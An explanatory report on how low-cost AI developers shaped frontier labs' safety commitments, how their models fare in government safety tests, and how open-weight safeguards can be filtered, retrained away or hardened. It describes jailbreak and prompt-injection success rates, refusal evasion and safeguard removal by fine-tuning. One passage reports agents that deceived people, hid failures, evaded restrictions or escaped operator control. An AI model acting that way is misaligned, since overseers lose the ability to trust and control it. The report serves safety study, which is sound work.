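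Williams and Freund still see several drawbacks. Releasing a model after promising to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have brought in regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning that the company took the danger seriously. Other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was firmer than the footnote made it.

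Anthropic could have kept more unconditional promises without agreeing to an indefinite pause. Williams and Freund suggest promising a minimum level of staff or funding for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. A low-cost rival wouldn't make either promise much harder to fulfill.

The claim that a lab can't pause alone also needs qualifying, because a leading lab can stop for a few weeks and keep its position. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without any agreement with its competitors. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies remained among the leading labs. However, these pauses don't show that a lab could stop for as long as a difficult safety problem might take to solve.

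Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have told them this. He concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

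The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the strategy encourages other labs to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. He also argues that even the best current standards are far too low (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The effect Amodei describes would probably also be weaker for an entrant in Beijing or Hangzhou, which competes less directly with Anthropic for recruits.

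If Anthropic can't act alone, it has a strong reason to push for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that its efforts fell short of this. Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a draft bill leaked later that year was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal rules should mostly be a minimum, with states free to go further.

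### Which rivals changed the promises?

None of these frameworks names a competitor. Anthropic refers to "other frontier AI developers", and OpenAI to "another frontier AI model developer". Amodei is more specific in his essay, where he writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That concern would apply to a well-funded Chinese project at least as much as to a low-cost one. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but doesn't name the companies.

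| Date | Change | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its exception | A more flexible approach in the policy as a whole |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause | An unprotected release by another developer could raise the overall risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Dangerous misuse is more likely through tricks that get past a model's safeguards than through theft |
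| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Unclear tests, weak regulation and safeguards that are too hard to achieve alone |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face break-in |

Anthropic broadened its exception two months before DeepSeek released V3 and three months before R1, so neither model can have been the cause.

DeepSeek plausibly influenced OpenAI's clause, which came three months after R1. But Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report only weeks before the clause, and the wording fits a careless American rival just as well. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In the same update, OpenAI also removed political persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, saying that this risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, so competition was not its only reason for loosening its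 rules.

Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is the most important change, and the company explained it in the most detail. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, all of which would probably have existed even without low-cost entrants.

The science of testing was too uncertain to show whether the risk was high or low. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Faster competition makes this problem worse, but the release schedules of Anthropic and its American rivals would have been enough to cause it.

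Governments had moved slowly and were putting economic growth and competitiveness first. DeepSeek, a strong Chinese entrant, may have encouraged that attitude in Washington. This is the most plausible way it could have influenced Anthropic's rewrite, though Anthropic doesn't say that DeepSeek influenced it.

The highest security standards were also out of reach. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which says that protection against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. This would be true even if Anthropic had no competitors. Rivals matter only because they would put Anthropic at a disadvantage if it waited for such protection to exist.

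A lab that pauses alone loses its position first to its nearest rivals, which for Anthropic in February 2026 were OpenAI and Google. Two months later, DeepSeek estimated that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading closed models. If Anthropic had paused for two months, it would have had to worry about OpenAI and Google well before DeepSeek. By Anthropic's own reasoning, well-funded rivals were therefore enough to justify rewriting its safety commitments, and low-cost entrants were at most a secondary cause.

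Anthropic's policy says the feared situation "has not yet arisen," but that version took effect eight days before Kimi K3's launch. K3 might have changed that, but Anthropic had not replaced the version by mid-November, so the policy can't show whether K3 had this effect.

### Duties that don't depend on rivals

The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the dangers of its released models and of some it uses only internally, and explain why the company believes the benefits justify those dangers. System cards, by contrast, don't have to assess overall risk.

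Anthropic can still cite its rivals as a reason to go ahead when the danger from the industry is high. If it does, its report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use a careless entrant as an excuse.

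The reports have already exposed Anthropic to outside criticism. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models as well as public ones. METR reviewed the section on AI research with access to the full text. Anthropic had said progress was speeding up by a factor of less than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limited what the public could check in a report meant to make Anthropic more open.

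Anthropic has met at least one of the goals in the public safety plan it introduced with version 3.0. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress, and it does not treat the goals as binding.

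Laws now give labs' safety commitments firmer support. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all draw on the labs' voluntary frameworks. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

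OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and the EU in May 2026. Under this framework, if the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model until it has reduced that risk. The rule makes no allowance for careless rivals. OpenAI largely decides what level is acceptable, and the law doesn't set a precise standard. But even if OpenAI used its competitor clause to relax the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to meet its commitments under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

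These laws may cover low-cost entrants less fully than the leaders. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework. A common rule of thumb estimates training calculations as six times a model's active parameters times its training tokens. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that gives about 10²⁵, a tenth of California's threshold. Kimi K3 would have needed about 2 × 10²⁵ if it trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro. These estimates leave out post-training, which also counts towards the threshold, but both models could perform close to the frontier and still fall outside the California law. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose systemic risk, so its rules are more likely to apply to K3, while V4-Pro would be close to the threshold.

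## Safety practice at the low-cost entrants

DeepSeek and Z.ai have both promised to test their models for severe risks, much as the American labs have. But by mid-2026 neither had published a safety framework, so outsiders couldn't tell what either company would do if it found something dangerous in testing.

### What seventeen Chinese companies promised

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only one Chinese frontier developer, Z.ai. That December, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic version, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, citing some identical wording as evidence.

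| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Attack the company's own models to find severe threats (red-teaming) | Much the same |
| Transparency | Disclose what frontier models can and can't do | Much the same |
| Organisation | Set up internal structures responsible for safety | Much the same |
| Research | Study the risks of large models, and use them on global problems | Much the same |
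| Danger thresholds | Set red lines in advance and plan what to do if a model reaches them | Not a focus |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive security requirements |
| Open source | No specific line | Adopt appropriate safety measures |

The difference over red lines matters most, because under the Chinese text a company could find its model was dangerously good at hacking and release it anyway without clearly breaking a promise. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to strengthen the economy.

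The Chinese commitments have official support. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work on them. An earlier pledge from that alliance contributed to Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so these commitments could also become law.

The companies have disclosed little about how they have carried out their safety commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. This is a clearer failure for Z.ai because it had also signed the Seoul commitments, which were meant to produce such frameworks. The companies may do more testing than they disclose, but they would then be falling short on transparency.

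### What the developers report themselves

In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It rated safety higher when R1 was combined with a separate system that screens risky conversations, but people who download R1 don't automatically get that system. DeepSeek also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into giving workable plans for making explosives, and that further training could weaken a public model's protections.

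Those tests mainly covered whether R1 produces harmful text. The American labs' frameworks also cover how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, which takes a different kind of test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess on these risks from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, but they credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

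When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding results but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Two months later, Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and warned about what the model could do. The scores were also good advertising, since Z.ai was presenting the model as a tool for defenders.

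### How the entrants' grades compare

For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies. An overall score of 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
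| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Weak safety practice at low-cost developers extends beyond China to Mistral, which came last. It had no published framework either, and the reviewers said its leaders consistently played down the most extreme risks.

These grades partly measure disclosure, because reviewers can't give credit for undisclosed work. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which Z.ai did and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not. The institute also campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The index includes no grade for Moonshot, and its evidence predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

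### What government testers found

CAISI has tested most of the main Chinese releases. The table also includes its joint test of K3 with the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 models, September 2025 | Behind American models across 19 benchmarks | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models |
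| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at release, but behind the American leaders | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About eight months behind | – |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About six months behind overall and four in hacking | Never refused to develop attacks in ten longer tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Well behind in hacking | Did not prevent attempts at hacking |
| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | About four months behind | – |

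The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

GLM-5.2 did better on some of these tests. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded. But GLM-5.2 never refused when the task was to build a working attack on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Its refusals seem to have depended on how openly a request stated its purpose, so a hacker could probably avoid them by leaving the purpose out.

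In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how detailed the answers were but not whether they were correct, so this result doesn't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers but tested the American models through their developers' services, with the developers' filters on. This is a reasonable way to compare the risk of misuse, because a hacker can also run GLM-5.2 privately. The results are weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its own service, where it can also add filters.

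The two governments tested K3 on a simulated company network with about twenty computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best public American models completed it in six and seven. According to NIST, K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

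On a separate test of 41 known V8 flaws, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. The governments published these results on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later, on schedule.

CAISI has a stake in how American companies compare with Chinese ones. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and President Trump's AI plan assigned it to work with leading American developers, according to NIST. Its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation criticised the models' cost and censorship as well as their security. But CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Britain took part in the K3 test, and other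 researchers can repeat many of the tests because the weights and several benchmarks are public.

Developers have an interest in making their models look close to the frontier. DeepSeek said V4 was three to six months behind, while CAISI found a lag of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI test, whose answers couldn't have leaked into the training data.

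### Evaluations by Chinese organisations

Chinese researchers also test for extreme risks. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed Chinese and foreign models against "yellow lines" (early warnings) and "red lines" (intolerable danger). It found that no model had crossed any red line or the yellow line for hacking. It could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory also develops models, so it has a stake in the results. The hacking result is out of date, since GLM-5.3 and K3 are far more capable than the models of mid-2025.

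Z.ai worked with Tsinghua University, Nankai University and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, to test GLM-5.3, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). This gave Z.ai outside expertise, but the testers were its partners and their results appeared as part of the launch.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese entrant adopting an American safety practice and changing it. Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it also gave the model to selected security partners first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's protections. Z.ai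 then released the weights to everyone under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying open weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Moonshot had already delayed weights for almost as long, waiting eleven days between selling access to K3 and releasing its weights, compared with fourteen for Z.ai.

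Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux operating system. Two weeks is a short time to fix that many, though the people responsible for fixing them may have learned of some earlier.

Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and Z.ai admitted it couldn't control what people did with them.

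Outside tests suggest that GLM-5.3's refusal training was weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers see open rivals as unsafe. But GLM-5.3 also refused none of the hacking tasks set by Irregular, an AI security research firm.

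Testers disagree more about how capable GLM-5.3 is, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) shows. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 longer attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 may be better at attacking a single flaw than at carrying an attack through many stages. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has less direct interest in the rivalry, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

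Reuters identified at least 20 studies in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control, as agents at American companies had. This doesn't show that Chinese developers control their agents better, because the public knows about the American incidents largely through disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that monitors or reports less would appear to have fewer incidents.

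### What Chinese law requires before release

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company offering the public a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The technical standard used for these assessments lists 31 risks, including content that threatens the state, discrimination, and violations of privacy or trade secrets. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. These requirements are a stricter condition for launching a chatbot than any voluntary American framework, but they mostly concern what the chatbot says.

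The standard's 2024 version also told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the misuse of AI for malware or for biological and chemical weapons. It set no pass mark for these dangers. A separate government-backed safety framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it.

The interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they apply more directly to DeepSeek's Chinese app than to a copy of its weights in another country. The October 2026 proposal to require approval before frontier models go abroad would not fill this gap, because it would approve open-source technology automatically.

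The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that the ratings of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. They described leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". Z.ai had said by late 2025 that it was developing a plan for such risks, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but the reviewers still gave the company an F for existential safety in 2026.

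### Why the entrants do less

A shortage of money and staff explains some of the gap. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its spending on research computing was less than a twentieth of OpenAI's. Specialists in biological weapons or computer security are expensive, and a small company may prefer to hire people who can improve its next model.

But some of the missing safety work is cheap. The British and American governments produced a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking skills within a week of its launch, though they already had the tests and staff. Writing down what the company will do if a model fails such a test costs even less. Z.ai was worth about $65 billion by July 2026 and could have paid for both. Richer companies don't always do better. Alibaba scored slightly lower than Z.ai in the index, and xAI lower still.

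Developers may also see less danger in a model that trails the frontier. This was a reasonable view for much of 2025, when stronger closed models were already available and DeepSeek's were well behind. Z.ai's behaviour is consistent with this view, since it first delayed releasing weights for safety reasons when its model came close to the leading models in hacking ability.

The argument that trailing models are safer gets weaker as the lag shrinks, because it holds only if defenders have used the lag to fix the weaknesses those models can exploit. UK AISI now puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, compared with six to ten months previously. Followers may also be releasing, without safeguards, capabilities that the leaders had restricted. According to a report republished by traeai, Z.ai itself warned of "clear dual-use risks" in GLM-5.3, so it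 can't have thought the model was harmless when it released the weights.

Z.ai's priorities are the best remaining explanation for GLM-5.3's weak safeguards. The company had the staff to train the model to find security flaws and to organise tests with universities and security companies, yet simple techniques defeated the safeguards. Chinese regulators reward control over political content more than limits on hacking, and releasing open weights attracts users. An open-weight developer also has less reason to work on refusal training, since any user can remove it. Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral operates under European law and has similar safety grades.

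## Making models safe once their weights are public

Refusal training was the only one of GLM-5.3's three protections that remained in the downloadable version. Other open-weight developers have the same problem, because much of what makes a closed model safe to offer is outside the model.

### What a download leaves behind

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
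| Monitoring | The developer can see requests and answers | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | Cut off the user | There is no account to ban |
| Filters on requests and answers | The user can't switch them off | The user can switch them off |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw or replace the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Refusal training | Works unless clever wording gets round it | Works until someone retrains the model |
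| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Remain | Remain until someone fills them |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe a recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has had over three million downloads a month. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, stopping downloads or publishing a better replacement can still slow the spread of a bad model.

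Some developers publish filters along with the weights. Honest companies can build these into their products, but someone with bad intentions will leave them out.

Refusal training is only slightly harder to remove. A user can do it by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a fairly small set of new examples. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

Open weights can make closed models less safe too. Attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Finding these weaknesses by querying the closed model is harder because its developer monitors the queries.

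### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned something dangerous, removing its safeguards won't reveal it. Researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to keep the models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured the result with harmless questions on related topics.

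The filter used a list of key terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 relevant documents. Software flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms, which caught about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document. In the milder version, a small classifier rechecked the documents flagged for the final phase, which reduced removals there from 9.4% to 5.0%.

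Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, whereas training computation also depends on the size of the model. By this arithmetic, filtering DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens in the same way would have added about 0.15% to its computation, or less than $10,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. This estimate excludes the work of building the filter and checking what it removes. Even so, lack of money is a poor reason for a low-cost entrant not to filter.

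The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. When the test presented each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the sensitive biology. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of those added defences but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous.

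The method has several weaknesses:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well. An added defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. No combination of defences survived both fine-tuning and supplied text.
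- The 10,000-step attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could easily continue for longer. Good data may be the real obstacle, since the harmless set of documents and tests used in the study had cost more than $200,000 to create.
- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

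OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not halved those sources. A model may need very little text to learn a subject, in which case halving that text would achieve far less than removing nearly all of it.

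### Finer filters and removable parts

One method published in 2026 removes less of the useful text from the training data, and another lets the developer keep a complete version of the model. Rathi and Radford (2026) took the first approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model at medicine with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. The effect grew with model size, which is promising for frontier developers.

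Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave their models a separate module for each sensitive subject. When a model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the network does so only some of the time. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. But the researchers tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, while *Deep Ignorance* used some 600 times as many.

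*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, the design DeepSeek and Moonshot use. The developer trains the router to send hazardous material to particular experts, then removes those experts from the public version. This would fit the low-cost entrants' existing designs better than a method that requires a new architecture.

The models tested in this work are all far smaller than frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Which subject the safeguard covers may matter even more than model size. The most worrying abilities of K3 and GLM-5.3 are in hacking, where attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list filtering in such areas as an open problem. Roland and colleagues did include a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the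 model predicted text from research papers, not whether it could break into a network. The best available safeguard for open weights is therefore least proven against hacking, the danger that recent entrants have made most pressing.

### Making safeguards hard to remove

Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. One approach is to imitate an attacker during safety training, so that the model learns to stay safe after someone alters it. Another is unlearning, which is meant to erase knowledge the model already has.

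Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers break the best methods within several hundred. Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has restored some of it, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

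The main advance in this area in 2026 has been better evidence that defences against tampering fail. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) created *TamperBench*, a common test that lets researchers compare defences fairly. They tried nine ways of altering 21 open models, including five versions with added defences, and searched for the most effective settings for each. For every model, at least one alteration made it comply with harmful requests while lowering its score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth.

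Even a large improvement might not help much in practice. An attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run thousands of fine-tuning steps on a small model. Fine-tuning a model as large as K3 takes far more hardware and skill, which keeps out most individuals. But one well-equipped group could remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone.

### Testing the worst version first

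A developer that can't stop people from altering its model can at least test before release how dangerous an altered version would be. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to stop refusing requests and then to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods, so few real attackers could have done better at the time.

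Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing requests. The retrained model beat OpenAI's o3, a closed model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. Retraining hardly helped with hacking. The original model already complied with the requests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

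OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that even the company's own methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and it released the weights.

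This test was more demanding than checking whether the original model refuses bad requests, but it has limits. OpenAI tested its own product, although METR and SecureBio gave feedback. The researchers had little training data for some skills and used fairly simple tools, so they may have underestimated the worst case. The result will also become outdated, because attackers can combine the same weights with training methods and tools developed after 2025.

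Other developers have been slow to adopt this kind of test. Casper's group examined technical reports for the most-downloaded 2025 models from ten organisations and found it only for gpt-oss. In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues called such tests a necessary step before an open release. Z.ai and the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI jointly produced the framework, so a leading Chinese entrant now endorses the practice in principle. However, the framework only makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to following them.

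### Releasing a model in stages

Before publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone, a developer can offer the model through its own servers or give it only to selected researchers and companies. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses and improve the refusal training while it still controls every copy. Under the new framework, a model in the middle of three danger zones should get a restricted or gradual release, and a model in the top zone should not be released. The framework's main example is Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3.

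Once the weights are public, the earlier restrictions no longer have any effect. A staged release helps only if someone uses the delay well, for example by fixing software that the model can attack.

A developer could instead keep part of the model on its own servers permanently. Users would run the rest on their own machines, and neither part would work alone. Casper and colleagues write that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small, and that constant communication between the two parts slows the model down. Deleting a sensitive module avoids the delay, because the public version runs without that module. Deletion could also make the restriction permanent, if attackers can't cheaply restore the module.

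### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The argument for OpenAI's competitor clause is similar. This reasoning focuses on what a developer's decision can change, but under it every open release makes the next one easier to justify.

Low-cost entrants supplied much of the baseline for gpt-oss, which OpenAI compared with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the two low-cost entrants' models performed about as well as gpt-oss on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. Without these Chinese models, gpt-oss would have seemed a larger advance.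 But they did not affect the answer to OpenAI's first question, because the High threshold doesn't depend on what other developers have released.

Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study but too late for SecureBio's tests, so those tests compared gpt-oss only with older models. OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss but not the other models, which made the others look weaker than they could be. Both problems would tend to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what existing models could already do.

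The main objection is that many small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the best open model scores 60. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 4 points higher than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only 4 points, but the fifth model scores 80. Cheap training makes this more likely because more developers can release such models, with less time between releases.

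Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A fixed limit would stop the sequence at 80, whoever took the last step, but only if developers agreed on the limit and respected it.

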